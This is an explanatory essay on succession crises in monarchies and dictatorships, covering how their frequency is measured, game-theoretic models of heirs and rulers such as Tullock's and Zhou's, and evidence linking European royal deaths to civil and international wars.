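# Succession crises in monarchies and autocracies: how often they happened, why, and what they imply for rulers who hold superintelligent AI

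## What a succession crisis is and how its frequency is counted

A succession crisis is a struggle over who rules that breaks out when a ruler dies or is expected to die soon. Such crises occurred in medieval kingdoms and still occur in modern dictatorships. Their frequency can be calculated in several valid ways, which differ in the events they count and in what they divide that count by.

The English succession crisis of 1066 began when King Edward the Confessor died childless on 5 January. His closest relative, his great-nephew Edgar, was young and had no powerful supporters. Edward's brother-in-law Harold Godwinson, Earl of Wessex and head of the strongest family in the country, took the crown the next day. Duke William of Normandy and King Harald Hardrada of Norway also claimed it. Harold defeated and killed Hardrada at Stamford Bridge in September, then died fighting William's army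 at Hastings on 14 October. The Archbishop of York and the leading citizens of London then put Edgar forward as king, but nobody crowned him and he submitted to William.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014), a study of European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, traces the invasion to doubt about who the rightful heir was. Kings who appointed their successors often put off the choice or changed their minds, which left more than one man with a claim to the throne.

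Power changed hands twice in 1066, from Edward to Harold and from Harold to William, so a historian could count one crisis or two. The armies that attacked Harold came from abroad, so a list of civil wars might leave 1066 out.

### Rulers and regimes

A succession is the passing of supreme power from one ruler to the next, whatever the reason. It is a succession crisis if rival claimants or factions fight, stage a coup or bring down the regime, either at the handover or when they expect one. A deposition is a narrower event, in which domestic rivals remove a living ruler through murder, forced abdication or civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell count a king who died in a civil war as deposed, but not one who died fighting foreign enemies, so by their rule Harold was not deposed.

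The elite are the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, such as nobles, generals, ministers or party leaders. The regime is the group and the rules that decide who governs, and it can outlive any one ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *New Data Set*, a catalogue of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, identify a regime by which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, the regime continued under Hosni Mubarak, a military officer from Sadat's inner circle. In Iran, the last Shah inherited the throne from his father within one regime, but the clerics who overthrew him in 1979 ended that regime by installing a new elite under new rules.

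Geddes and colleagues distinguish between a leader's tenure, the duration of a regime, and an unbroken spell of autocracy, which may contain several regimes. Without these distinctions, a study that recorded only whether Iran was a democracy would show no change in 1979, while one that recorded only changes of leader would treat Egypt and Iran alike. Geddes and colleagues calculate that scholars who use changes of leader as a proxy for changes of regime understate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent.

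In a personalist dictatorship, one person holds power without sharing it with a party, junta or royal family. Formal institutions are a poor guide to whether a dictatorship is personalist. Two countries may have identical constitutions and each have a military officer as president, but if fellow officers can restrain the president in the first country and nobody can in the second, only the second is a personalist dictatorship.

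### How monarchies chose a ruler

Kokkonen and Sundell define a monarchy as a system in which law or custom entitles one person to rule for life. European monarchies had four main ways of deciding who would rule next.

- **Election.** A small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Anglo-Saxon England, the Nordic countries and the Holy Roman Empire all did this at some time. The usual justification was the need for a capable war leader.
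- **Appointment.** The ruler named an heir. In some elective monarchies this grew into a custom, and in Russia under Peter the Great it was law.
- **Agnatic seniority.** The throne went to the ruler's next brother before any son. After the last brother it passed to the eldest brother's eldest living son, and the round began again. Piast Poland and Kievan Rus followed this rule.
- **Primogeniture.** The eldest child inherited, usually the eldest son. In the most common version, the eldest living son and his male descendants came first.

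These orders carry different dangers. Without an obvious heir, the elite may fail to agree on one (the coordination problem). An heir whom everybody can identify may try to take the throne early (the crown-prince problem). Kokkonen and Sundell combine appointment and election in a single category, "election/selection", so their figures can't be used to compare kings who named an heir with kings who left the choice to the nobles.

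### Four outcomes

People often call a succession "violent" or "failed" without specifying whether there was a contested claim, a civil war, the fall of the successor soon afterwards, or the end of the regime. One of these often happens without the others.

When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine years old. The political scientist Jørgen Møller writes on Oxford University Press's OUPblog that the regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war on the boy's behalf while the French crown prince tried to take the throne. Henry faced a rival claim and a war, but he kept his crown and the monarchy survived. In 1066 there were rival claims, a successor who lasted nine months, and a conquest that replaced the old elite, but no civil war in the strict sense. Sadat was murdered, but his death led to none of the four.

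The count also depends on when a crisis has to begin. English barons had rebelled in 1215, while John was still alive, so a scholar who counts only wars that began after a ruler's death would leave this one out, even though a nine-year-old's disputed throne is close to most people's idea of a succession crisis. It also matters how long after the death a scholar keeps looking. Political Violence at Glance's *the king is dead long live the king* (2015), a blog post about leaders who died in office, looks for civil war in the year of the death and the year after, and checks separately for anarchic breakdown, political transition and foreign intervention. A period of that length would include a fall like Harold's but miss the overthrow of a successor whom the generals tolerated for three years.

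### Crises that come before the death

Some rulers lose power because others expect them to die soon. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when mass protests drove them out. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) argue in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* that supporters who no longer expected years of rewards from a sick man had little reason to suppress the protests. Neither ruler died in office, so a study that starts from a list of deaths in office will miss both, even though the approaching succession may well have caused their fall. Møller notes that European monarchs also sometimes lost their thrones because others expected a succession.

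To catch such cases, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worked backwards from obituaries. They gave each leader a score for every year in office,

$$\text{closeness to death} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the number of years left until the leader's natural death, and the score is zero if $d$ is greater than five. A president who died of cancer in 1990 scores 1 in that year, 1/2 in 1989, 1/6 in 1985 and 0 in 1984. They then separated chronic illnesses, which close advisers would have noticed, from acute ones such as infections, which nobody could foresee. If the expectation of death is what loosens loyalty, the score should predict the fall of the chronically ill much better than the fall of the others.

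By design, the method scores murdered leaders zero throughout, because nobody can know when they would have died of natural causes. A dying dictator shot by his own generals is therefore recorded as healthy, so the measured effect of illness is probably too small.

### What to divide by

A rate per succession is the share of handovers that brought a crisis. A rate per reign is the share of rulers who met a given fate, most often deposition, at any point in their reign. A rate per ruler-year is the number of events divided by the total years the rulers spent on the throne. Reigns and successions are nearly equal in number, since almost every reign ends in a handover, but scholars usually use the per-reign and per-succession rates to measure different events.

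Two invented kingdoms, Norland and Sudland, each have 200 years of records. Norland had 10 reigns, averaging 20 years. Four ended in a crisis, of which one was a deposition and three were wars that broke out after the king died naturally. Sudland had 40 reigns, averaging 5 years. Eight ended in a crisis, of which six were depositions and two were wars after a natural death.

| Measure | Norland | Sudland |
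|---|---|---|
| Successions that brought a crisis | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Reigns that ended in deposition | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Crises per 100 ruler-years | 2 | 4 |

Norland is twice as dangerous as Sudland per succession but half as dangerous per year. Over a century, Norland can expect two crises in five handovers, and Sudland four in twenty. A courtier whose king is dying should use the rate per succession, which is lower in Sudland, while a family planning for the next century should prefer Norland because it can expect fewer crises there. Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, in *The Changing of the Guard*, call the transfer of power a moment of vulnerability for political systems. If that is right, many fairly safe handovers can add up to a large total risk for a state.

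One can convert between the measures, given the average length of a reign:

$$\text{events per reign} = \text{events per ruler-year} \times \text{average reign in years}$$

The University of Cambridge's account of Manuel Eisner's study of 1,513 European monarchs gives the same murders both as 15 percent of all royal deaths and as 10 murders per 1,000 years of rule. The two figures are consistent if the average reign lasted about 15 years. The percentage sounds worse, and readers who compare it with a yearly rate from another study will greatly overestimate how often these monarchs were murdered.

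An average yearly rate also hides changes within a reign. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the danger vary with time by means of a Weibull model, in which the hazard (the risk of removal at time $t$ for a leader who has lasted until then) is

$$H(t) = p\lambda t^{p-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the level of risk and $p$ determines how it changes over time. The risk is constant if $p = 1$, but if $p = 0.5$, a leader in year four faces half the risk they faced in year one. Two states could therefore have the same average risk even if one of them has nearly all of its risk in the first months after a handover.

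Such models have to treat rulers who die peacefully differently from those who are deposed. If a king dies of fever after twelve years, we know that he ruled for twelve years without being deposed, but not whether he would have been deposed had he lived longer. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and the model still counts the twelve years as time without a deposition.

### Why natural deaths are the cleanest test

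Civil wars could cluster in the years just after a change of ruler even if changes of ruler did not cause them. A lost campaign or an empty treasury can both provoke nobles into a coup and start a war, so the coup may be a symptom of the same instability as the war. Natural deaths mostly avoid this problem because their timing is largely unrelated to military or financial trouble. If war breaks out more often after such deaths than in comparable years without one, the handover itself is the likely cause.

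Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used this reasoning to study economic growth. They included leaders who died of illness or in accidents but left out assassinations, since trouble in the country may prompt an assassination just as it prompts a coup. They also checked whether the deaths came at random times. Neither growth nor changes in the terms of trade predicted them. The exchange rate did at first, but only because of a few huge devaluations in years when no leader in the sample died. They then moved each death five or six years earlier and found no unusual change in growth around the false dates. Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, applied the same reasoning to civil war, using monarchs in 28 states over 800 years.

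The method leaves few cases to study. Jones and Olken began with 1,294 periods of leadership and ended with 57 usable deaths. The leaders who died in office were also eight years older than the average leader in power, so the people around them had probably given more thought to the succession. Although the timing of the deaths is random, the sample still has a selection problem, because a ruler can die naturally in office only if nobody has removed him first. Where the elite expected the worst from a succession and removed the ruler early, the case drops out of the sample, so the remaining cases may lean towards better-prepared regimes.

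### Where the counts go wrong

Kokkonen and Sundell start in the year 1000 because reliable sources from before then are very scarce, and they have to start later for some states. Even where the sources are good, scholars disagree about what happened to a king. An earlier reference work, John Morby's *Dynasties of the World*, does not distinguish between domestic and foreign depositions. It also doesn't count monarchs as deposed if they were murdered or died in civil wars, except for Richard III at Bosworth. The share of kings deposed is at least twice as high in Kokkonen and Sundell's coding as in Morby's, both for elected kings and for kings under primogeniture.

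They count a death as murder only in obvious cases, where the killers used physical force, and ignore unverified rumours of assassination. This is sensible, but it means that a ruler who was secretly poisoned is recorded as dying naturally, which lowers the count of depositions and introduces errors into the natural-death test. Modern records have a similar weakness. Of the 1,048 leaders in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data who died within ten years of leaving office, 198 have a cause of death no more precise than "heart attack" or "natural causes", so nobody can tell whether the court expected the death. Jones and Olken reran their tests without heart attacks, and again without air crashes, because those two kinds of death attract the most conspiracy theories.

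The coding of succession laws may also introduce bias. To exclude laws that were never followed in practice, Kokkonen and Sundell count a law as in force only if at least one succession followed it and the new ruler was not deposed in his first year. But a kingdom that adopted primogeniture and saw the first heir overthrown within months would not count as a case of primogeniture. Since most changes of law in the period were towards primogeniture, the test may make primogeniture look somewhat more stable than it was.

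States also drop out of the data when they lose their independence. Anglo-Saxon England contributes only 66 years to a dataset that begins in 1000, and its last king is recorded as a casualty of foreign war. Other states lost their independence peacefully, when one monarch inherited two thrones and the realms merged. The calm later centuries in such data therefore come only from the states that lasted, and a succession crisis that helped a conqueror may never be recorded as a crisis. Kokkonen and Sundell give an example from outside Europe in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. When Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1531, he exploited a war between two brothers over the throne.

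## Why a ruler's death invites a struggle

Theorists of succession have found that wars like that of the Inca brothers can have a cause other than ambition. Courtiers and heirs who would all prefer peace may still fight, because each expects the others to.

### Hobbes's "artificial eternity"

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people governed by one man return to a condition of war as soon as he dies, unless they have arranged for his power to outlive him. He called this arrangement, commonly known as the right of succession, an "artificial eternity of life" (in the chapter *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*).

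Hobbes's reasoning is partly legal. A king's subjects can act together only through him, so when he dies they can't elect a replacement, because an election is a joint act. Each man then has an equal right to follow whoever he thinks will protect him, or to defend himself. Hobbes concluded that the king must settle the succession while he is alive. In his view, if a known assembly has the right to choose the next king, that assembly was already the real sovereign. Succession is easier in an aristocratic assembly, since the surviving members can fill each vacancy.

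Hobbes also explained how to identify the heir. The king's declared will comes first, then custom. If there is neither, people should presume that he wanted the monarchy to continue and preferred his children to anyone else, sons to daughters, and a brother to a stranger. Like Hobbes, Kokkonen and Sundell describe the dependence on one man. They compare an autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone, and a democracy to a web of institutions that carry on when one of them changes its leader.

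This account has two gaps. First, a king who is free to choose anyone is also free to change his mind. Montesquieu, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, thought that the Czar's right to name any successor he liked produced "a thousand revolutions" in Russia. Second, Hobbes did not discuss what the chosen heir might do while the king was still alive. He came close when he argued that nobody who could profit from a child king's death should be the child's guardian. An adult king's heir also stands to profit from the king's death.

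Any court will predictably have ambitious subjects, so monarchy bears some of the blame for disorder under a child king, although Hobbes blamed only the subjects. The regents of the young Henry III had to fight a civil war, make a series of political concessions and repeatedly reconfirm Magna Carta, according to Møller's *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022).

### The coordination problem

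Kokkonen and Sundell start from the interests of the elite. A ruler shares his income with them in return for their loyalty, so they want the regime to last. If he dies and they can't agree on a successor, the regime falls and they fight over the throne. A few of them might gain from the fight, but none can be sure of winning, and the winner will probably get rid of his competitors, so most would rather keep what they have.

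Wanting the same thing isn't enough, however. Suppose that two generals, Aldo and Bruno, serve a king who has no heir. Each values the throne at 100 and second place under the other man at 40. Losing a war means death, which each counts as −100. If they fight on equal terms, each can expect

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 100 = 0$$

Aldo and Bruno would therefore both do better to agree on either of them as ruler than to fight. But each wants to be the one who rules, so each may hold out in the hope that the other gives way.

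Suppose whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time. The attacker can expect 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = 30, and the man he attacks can expect −30. If the king names Aldo and both generals believe the choice will hold, Bruno gets 40 by accepting it and 30 by attacking, so he accepts. If the king names nobody, each general has to guess what the other is planning. Bruno would attack if he thought Aldo was about to. Aldo can work this out, and he has the same reason to attack first. If Bruno recruits troops for his own protection, they will look to Aldo like preparation for an attack.

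The struggle often begins before the ruler dies. Kokkonen and Sundell, citing the political scientist John Herz, argue that members of a regime without a successor anticipate the struggle and plan for it. Some may even stage a coup while the ruler is alive, because the leader of a successful coup becomes a focal point, someone people support because they expect others to. Montesquieu argued that contenders are more ambitious when the line of succession is unclear, because they expect prison or execution if somebody else wins.

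Rush (1962), in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, thought that a succession crisis was certain in any personal dictatorship and that its approach influenced the years before it. His claim about the earlier years follows from the theory, but his claim that a crisis is certain is too strong, because if Aldo and Bruno both expect Aldo to rule, neither has a reason to fight.

### Supporters who stop waiting

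Even without a rival general, an ageing ruler has trouble keeping his supporters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors explain this with their selectorate model, in which the selectorate is the set of people with a say in who rules. In each round of the model, as described in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2022), the ruler and a challenger compete to build the larger coalition by offering supporters private rewards and public goods. A ruler who wins faces a new, randomly chosen challenger in the next round. Backing him gives his supporters no hold over him, so he can replace them whenever he likes.

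Loyalty in such a system is worth only the payments that a supporter still expects. Suppose that a minister receives 10 a year and that the king has a constant chance $m$ of dying each year. Counting this year's payment and ignoring any preference for early money, the minister can expect

$$\frac{10}{m}$$

in total. If $m$ is 5 percent, that comes to 200. If the king falls ill and $m$ rises to 50 percent, it comes to 20. A challenger who credibly offers the minister 50 would fail in the first case and succeed in the second, though the king is paying exactly the same salary as before.

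An heir can change this calculation. Kokkonen and Sundell, drawing on Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors and on the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, argue that a ruler with a successor can give his elite some assurance that the regime will survive him and keep rewarding them. A young successor is worth more to them than an old one because he can reward them for longer. But in the selectorate model, the new ruler doesn't have to keep the old one's ministers, so the assurance works only if they believe the heir will need them too.

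### The crown-prince problem

Naming an heir reassures the elite, but rulers hesitate to do it because the heir might overthrow them. Herz described this in 1952 as the crown-prince problem. The heir will rule as soon as the present ruler dies, which gives him a motive for a coup. He also has the means, because officials who expect to serve him later will seek his favour now.

Rulers have good reason to fear the people closest to them. Kokkonen and Sundell cite Milan Svolik's finding that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 were removed unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those removals.

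This danger grows as the ruler solves the coordination problem more thoroughly. To discourage Bruno from fighting, Aldo must look certain to win, so he needs troops, money and allies before the king dies, and he could use them all against the king. If the king withholds them, Aldo is harmless for now but may lose the throne soon after he inherits it. *The successor's dilemma in China's single party political system* (2011) describes the same choice from the side of the heir, who may threaten the ruler if he promotes himself but may lose his office once the ruler is gone if he fails to win recognition.

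By Rush's account, Joseph Stalin intended Georgy Malenkov to succeed him, but in his last years he gave Nikita Khrushchev control of key parts of the party machine so that Malenkov couldn't challenge Stalin. Rush suggests that some weakness in Malenkov's political personality may have made him both a suitable heir and poor at fighting for power. Malenkov never moved against Stalin, but the power Stalin had given Khrushchev helped Khrushchev defeat Malenkov after Stalin's death.

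Meng and colleagues find this trade-off wherever dictators share power. A rival who commands troops can punish a ruler for breaking a promise, which makes the promise more believable, but he can also use the troops to take over. They consider the overall effect on the ruler's survival ambiguous.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler could ease the difficulty by choosing an heir much younger than himself. A son can expect many years on the throne even if his father dies naturally, so he is "wise to simply wait". A brother or a general is usually closer to the ruler in age and would have fewer years to rule if he waited. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* also attributes to Tullock the view that hereditary succession served the elite as a whole by insulating them from power struggles that might destabilise the regime. Kokkonen and Sundell later tested his argument on European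 monarchs.

### When an heir should wait

A simple inequality makes Tullock's reasoning exact. Let the heir have $L$ years to live and the ruler $T$. A coup succeeds with probability $p$ and gives the heir all $L$ years on the throne, while a failed coup gives him nothing. If he waits, he inherits with probability $q$ and rules for the remaining $L - T$ years. An heir who wants as many years on the throne as possible strikes if

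$$p \times L > q \times (L - T)$$

Suppose the ruler has 15 years left, a coup has an even chance of success ($p = 0.5$), and an heir who waits will probably inherit ($q = 0.9$).

| Heir | Years left ($L$) | Expected years if he strikes | Expected years if he waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 45 | 22.5 | 27 | Waits |
| Brother | 19 | 9.5 | 3.6 | Strikes |

The brother's chance of success is no better than the son's, but he strikes because waiting would use up 15 of his 19 remaining years. With these values of $p$ and $q$, any heir with less than about 34 years left should strike.

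The son's chance of inheriting, $q$, falls if his father remarries and begins to favour a younger child, or if powerful nobles come to doubt the son's claim. At $q = 0.75$, waiting and a coup are equally good for him, and below that he should strike. If $q$ falls as low as $p$, every heir should strike, however young, because waiting then offers fewer years on the throne without better odds of reaching it. Even a guarantee of inheriting could not make the brother wait, because he could expect only four years from waiting and 9.5 from a coup.

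Dividing both sides by $q \times L$ gives a more revealing version. The heir strikes if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 - \frac{T}{L}$$

The son's decision depends only on the ratio of $p$, his chance of winning a coup, to $q$, his chance of holding the throne after the king's death. A king who halves his son's forces might reduce $p$ from 0.5 to 0.25, but if this also halves $q$ from 0.9 to 0.45, the son's decision is unchanged. To make himself safer, the king needs to lower $p$ relative to $q$. A law that everyone respects might do this, since it helps the lawful heir after the king's death without giving him extra soldiers beforehand.

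The inequality leaves out three things that make real heirs more patient than it implies. Many sons love their fathers too much to kill them at any odds. Heirs also fear execution, which is worse than missing the throne. And a crown prince may live very well while he waits, but the inequality gives those years no value.

The formula also leaves out legitimacy. It assumes that a usurper keeps the throne until he dies, but people who obeyed the old king out of respect for the law may refuse to obey his killer. If a usurper could expect to keep the throne for only half of his remaining years, the return from striking would fall to 11.25 for the son and 4.75 for the brother, though the brother would still strike.

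Rival heirs make a struggle more likely. Each additional claimant lowers $q$ for the others and makes his own calculation, so a prince may attack his brothers while their father is alive to protect his place. The formula also leaves out the ruler's response. A real king who suspected his brother would probably remove him first.

### Fear on both sides

*Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) presents a model in which the ruler can act too. The model runs in periods of four stages each.

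1. If there is no successor, the ruler decides whether to name one. She may then die of natural causes, and the chance of this rises with every period. If she dies without a successor, the regime falls into chaos or collapses.
2. If she lives, her successor chooses how hard to work at gaining power. He gains a little even if he makes no special effort, because members of the elite gather around him.
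3. Both see how powerful he has become, and he decides whether to challenge her.
4. If he stays loyal, she decides whether to strip him of his title.

In Zhou's model, the ruler receives an income in every period and a bonus if her successor takes over peacefully. The successor wants only the throne, and he suffers the same loss whether his coup fails or he loses his title. Zhou justifies this harsh assumption with Chinese history. Of the 27 crown princes Zhou identifies as having lost their titles since 221 BC, 21 died on the orders of the emperor who removed them or the next one.

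Let $S$ be the successor's power relative to the ruler's. Then

$$\text{chance that a coup succeeds} = \min\{S, 1\}$$

$$\text{chance of taking the throne after a natural death} = \min\{S + w, 1\}$$

where $w$ is the extra protection that laws or customs give a lawful successor. These correspond roughly to $p$ and $q$ in the inequality above, and if $S = 0.5$ and $w = 0.4$, they have the same values as in the example. Without any protection ($w = 0$) the two chances are equal, which is the case in which every heir strikes.

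As the successor gains power, $p$ rises relative to $q$ and a coup becomes more attractive. But the ruler is also ageing, so the successor gains fewer years in power by striking. The simple inequality holds $p$ and $q$ fixed, so only the ageing counts, and the danger is greatest on the day the ruler names an heir. In Zhou's model, the successor starts out weak, so the danger is greatest in the middle of the relationship.

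Zhou divides that relationship into three phases. In the honeymoon, the successor is too weak to threaten anyone, so the ruler leaves him alone and he builds up his power as fast as he can. Mutual suspicion begins once he is strong enough to worry her but probably not strong enough to win. He keeps a low profile at first, but if she stays healthy for long, the amount of power she will tolerate in him shrinks faster than he can restrain his own growth, and he starts to prepare for a fight. In the last phase, the transition, the ruler is dying. She would gain almost nothing by removing her successor and would lose her chance of a peaceful handover, so she keeps him, and conflict becomes unlikely again.

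In this model, a successor who expects the ruler to remove him may strike first, even if he would rather wait and does not yet have a good chance of winning. The ruler watches the successor because he expects the same from him, so the two can come into conflict even if neither is greedy.

The dangerous middle phase occurs only if the successor starts out weak and the ruler stays healthy for a long time. If her health fails quickly, the honeymoon may lead straight into the transition. A ruler can also reduce the danger by choosing when to name her successor, and she should wait longer if the candidate is stronger.

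A fixed order of succession protects the lawful heir, which calms both ruler and heir, but it also takes away the ruler's control over when an heir is named. A healthy ruler may face a powerful heir whom she would not have named for another decade. Zhou gives Saudi Arabia as an example. King Abdullah appointed Muqrin deputy crown prince in 2014, which settled who would follow Abdullah's own successor, Salman. When Salman became king in 2015, he removed Muqrin, his half-brother, and within about two years he had also replaced the next heir with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman.

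The Chinese records fit the model fairly well. By custom, an empress's son had priority over his half-brothers and so had more protection. Emperors took an average of 1.56 years to name a crown prince whose mother was an empress, and 3.56 years otherwise. Conflict with the emperor followed for 8.7 percent of the empresses' sons and 20.1 percent of the others. But the first figure rests on only four conflicts among 46 princes, so five more would have nearly closed the gap. An empress's family may also have protected her son independently of custom. The figures don't test the claim that conflict peaks in the middle of the relationship, because they compare kinds of princes rather than stages.

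### Whether to name anyone

In Zhou's model, only the successor can attack the ruler. In a real court, a general or a cousin could do it too, and a successor who expects to inherit has a strong reason to stop them. Konrad and Mui's *The Prince* (2015 working paper, published in 2017 as *The prince—or better no prince?*) models a contest for power in which a ruler faces several potential challengers and may appoint one successor. The appointment makes the successor more dangerous to the ruler (the "elevated threat effect"), but the successor also helps protect the ruler from everyone else (the "barrier effect").

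Suppose that three nobles each have a 4 percent chance per year of overthrowing the king, or about 12 percent in total, and that appointing a prince as successor halves the risk from the nobles to 6 percent. If the prince has a 4 percent chance of overthrowing the king, the total risk falls to about 10 percent and the king is safer appointing him. If the prince has a 9 percent chance, the total rises to about 15 percent and the king is safer without a prince. Konrad and Mui determine when an appointment benefits the ruler on balance and lets him keep a larger share of the income from governing, so their result does not support a general rule against naming a successor.

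In an unpublished draft, Leon Taylor argues that a self-interested ruler will name no successor and will prefer to rely on a tacit understanding that long survival confers legitimacy. Zhou concludes instead that there always comes a time when naming a successor is better than leaving the position empty. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what the ruler wants, since Zhou's ruler values a peaceful handover and a purely selfish one would not.

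Even a selfish ruler can't ignore what happens after his death, because his ministers will have to live through it. They want him to name an heir well before he falls ill, but naming one is risky for him, so he prefers to wait as long as possible. The longer he delays, the more time they have to look for a successor themselves.

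## How often the death of a European monarch led to war

Wars in Europe clustered around royal deaths, as one would expect if ministers and heirs prepare for a struggle whenever a ruler's health fails. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* reports that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. Primogeniture reduced this risk, and wars of succession became far rarer after hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

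### Civil wars after natural deaths

Kokkonen and Sundell compiled a new list of civil wars and matched it with records of how each monarch's reign ended. They used deaths from old age, disease and accidents to leave out successions that rebels had caused. Doucette later borrowed this method for a study of medieval towns, *Autocratic Succession and Urban Regime Change*.

Plague complicates this method because it could kill a king and disrupt his kingdom in the same year. Doucette therefore compares towns only with other towns in the same year, so that a disaster like the Black Death affects both sides of the comparison.

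The evidence that royal deaths caused civil wars is better than the evidence that primogeniture prevented them, which comes from comparing elective and hereditary monarchies. Illness determined when a king died, but it did not determine whether his successor was elected. Kingdoms that adopted primogeniture may already have had stronger governments, and most adopted it when much else was changing too.

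### How many wars a death explains

Kokkonen and Sundell later expanded their work into a book with Møller, *The Politics of Succession* (2022). The publisher's description, in Aarhus University's *New book*, describes the deaths of rulers as "often associated with civil war". Most of these deaths could still have passed peacefully, even if a ruler's death greatly increased the risk of war.

Consider an invented kingdom that has 50 successions in 1,000 years. The chance that a civil war breaks out is 2 percent in an ordinary year and 6 percent in a succession year. The 50 succession years bring three wars, and the other 950 years bring 19. If $b$ is the risk in an ordinary year and $s$ the risk in a succession year, the share of succession-year wars that the successions caused is

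$$\frac{s-b}{s} = \frac{6-2}{6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

One of the three wars that followed a succession would therefore have happened anyway. Successions triple the risk of civil war in this kingdom, but 47 of the 50 are not followed by one, and successions cause only two of the kingdom's 22 wars.

Even those two might have broken out later if the king had lived. A duke who plans to rebel may wait until the king dies so that he faces an inexperienced heir. The king's death then determines when the war starts, but the duke's ambition is the deeper cause. If most succession wars were like this, there should be unusually few wars in the last years of a reign, and a law that calmed successions would mainly move rebellions to other years. A study of natural deaths can show that a death set off a war at a particular time, but showing that the war was avoidable requires following the same kingdom for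 longer.

### Foreign claimants

In *The King is Dead*, a working paper on the years 1000 to 1799, Kokkonen and Sundell (2017) found that successions after a monarch's natural death considerably increased the risk of both international and civil war. They found fewer civil wars in monarchies with primogeniture than in elective ones, but no evidence that primogeniture weakened the effect of successions on international wars.

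This difference makes sense because an obvious heir solves the coordination problem only for the kingdom's own nobles. A foreign king doesn't share their interest in a quiet succession and may gain a province from a fight. On OUPblog, Møller writes that foreign powers were tempted to intervene on behalf of a candidate and occasionally tried to win the throne for themselves. Hereditary succession could even give them a reason, since royal marriages spread claims across borders. The Hundred Years' War, one of several international wars that Kokkonen and Sundell trace to disputed successions, began with a disagreement over whether the French throne could pass through a woman.

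For example, the death of Charles II of Spain led to the War of the Spanish Succession. Charles was ill for most of his life and had no children. King Louis XIV of France and the Holy Roman Emperor Leopold I both had Spanish princesses as mothers and wives, so both families had a claim. While Charles was still alive, France, England and the Dutch Republic signed two treaties dividing up the Spanish empire. Charles wanted to keep it whole, and when he died on 1 November 1700, he left all of it to Louis's grandson, Philip of Anjou.

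Louis accepted the inheritance for Philip. Leopold went to war to win it for his younger son, Archduke Charles, and the English and Dutch joined him because they feared one family would control both France and Spain. Spain also split, with most of Castile supporting Philip and much of Catalonia, Aragon and Valencia supporting the archduke. Charles II had declared his successor, as Hobbes recommended, but this gave foreign governments no reason to accept his choice.

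Another natural death helped to end the war. In 1711 smallpox killed the archduke's elder brother, who had succeeded Leopold as emperor, and the archduke inherited Austria. The British did not want Spain united with either Austria or France, so they lost interest in his claim. Under the peace treaties of 1713 and 1714, Philip kept Spain and its American colonies but gave up his right to the French throne.

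A foreign ruler may also attack before the monarch dies. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) models a state that faces a peaceful ruler whose successor will be more aggressive. The successor could reopen any settlement negotiated with the present ruler. If a decisive victory would secure terms that the successor could not reopen, the state may attack now, even though it knows that the present ruler wants peace. The argument is theoretical and gives no rate. If such wars happened, they began before the succession, so a comparison that looks for wars after a king's death would count them as wars of ordinary years.

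The deaths of royals who did not rule could also lead to war. *Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) links the family trees of European royalty to records of wars. It examines the deaths of people who connected royal families and died for reasons unrelated to politics. If a queen was the only close link between her father and her husband, for example, her death left the two kings less closely related. Wars became substantially more frequent and lasted longer after such deaths. The share of European monarchs with kinship ties tripled over the period they studied, which Benzell and Cooke think helps to explain why European wars became less frequent.

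In the Spanish case, intermarriage seems to have made war more likely, since it gave both Louis and Leopold their claims. Both effects could be real, because a living daughter or sister at a foreign court may discourage war now, while her marriage gives her grandchildren a claim to fight over two generations later. Benzell and Cooke measured what happened when a link disappeared, so their result is weak evidence about that later risk.

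Wars of succession also made up a smaller share of European warfare than their fame suggests. Henry Brougham, Lord Chancellor of Britain in the 1830s, believed that between 1066 and the French Revolution they were more numerous and longer than all other wars combined. The political scientist Kalevi Holsti classified wars by the issues that caused them and reached much lower figures for the later part of that period.

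| Period | Share of wars with dynastic or succession claims among their main causes |
|---|---|
| 1648–1714 | 14% |
| 1715–1814 | 9% |
| 1815–1914 | 3% |
| 1918–1941 and 1945–1989 | 0% |

Bear Braumoeller, another political scientist, attributes the decline mostly to thrones becoming less valuable to outsiders, since inheriting one no longer secured territory or a lasting alliance. Holsti's percentages are shares of all wars, so they don't measure how likely a given royal death was to lead to war. A century with few successions and many trade wars would have a low share even if every succession led to war.

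### Murdered monarchs

Murders of monarchs also became rarer. Eisner counts 1.1 murders per 100 ruler-years in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. For a king who reigned 15 years, the risk of murder fell from roughly 16 percent to 3 percent.

Eisner's figures count murders of monarchs, not wars of succession, and either can happen without the other. Charles II of Spain died of natural causes, and more than a decade of war followed. An assassin fatally shot King Gustav III of Sweden in 1792, but his thirteen-year-old son succeeded him under a regent without a civil war.

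The two measures also differ because Kokkonen and Sundell rely on natural deaths, which exclude murdered kings. This gives the later centuries somewhat more weight in their test, because a larger share of those kings lived long enough to die of disease or old age. The murder rate also leaves out kings whom rivals deposed alive, whom Kokkonen and Sundell study in their work on depositions.

### Did chroniclers blame the succession?

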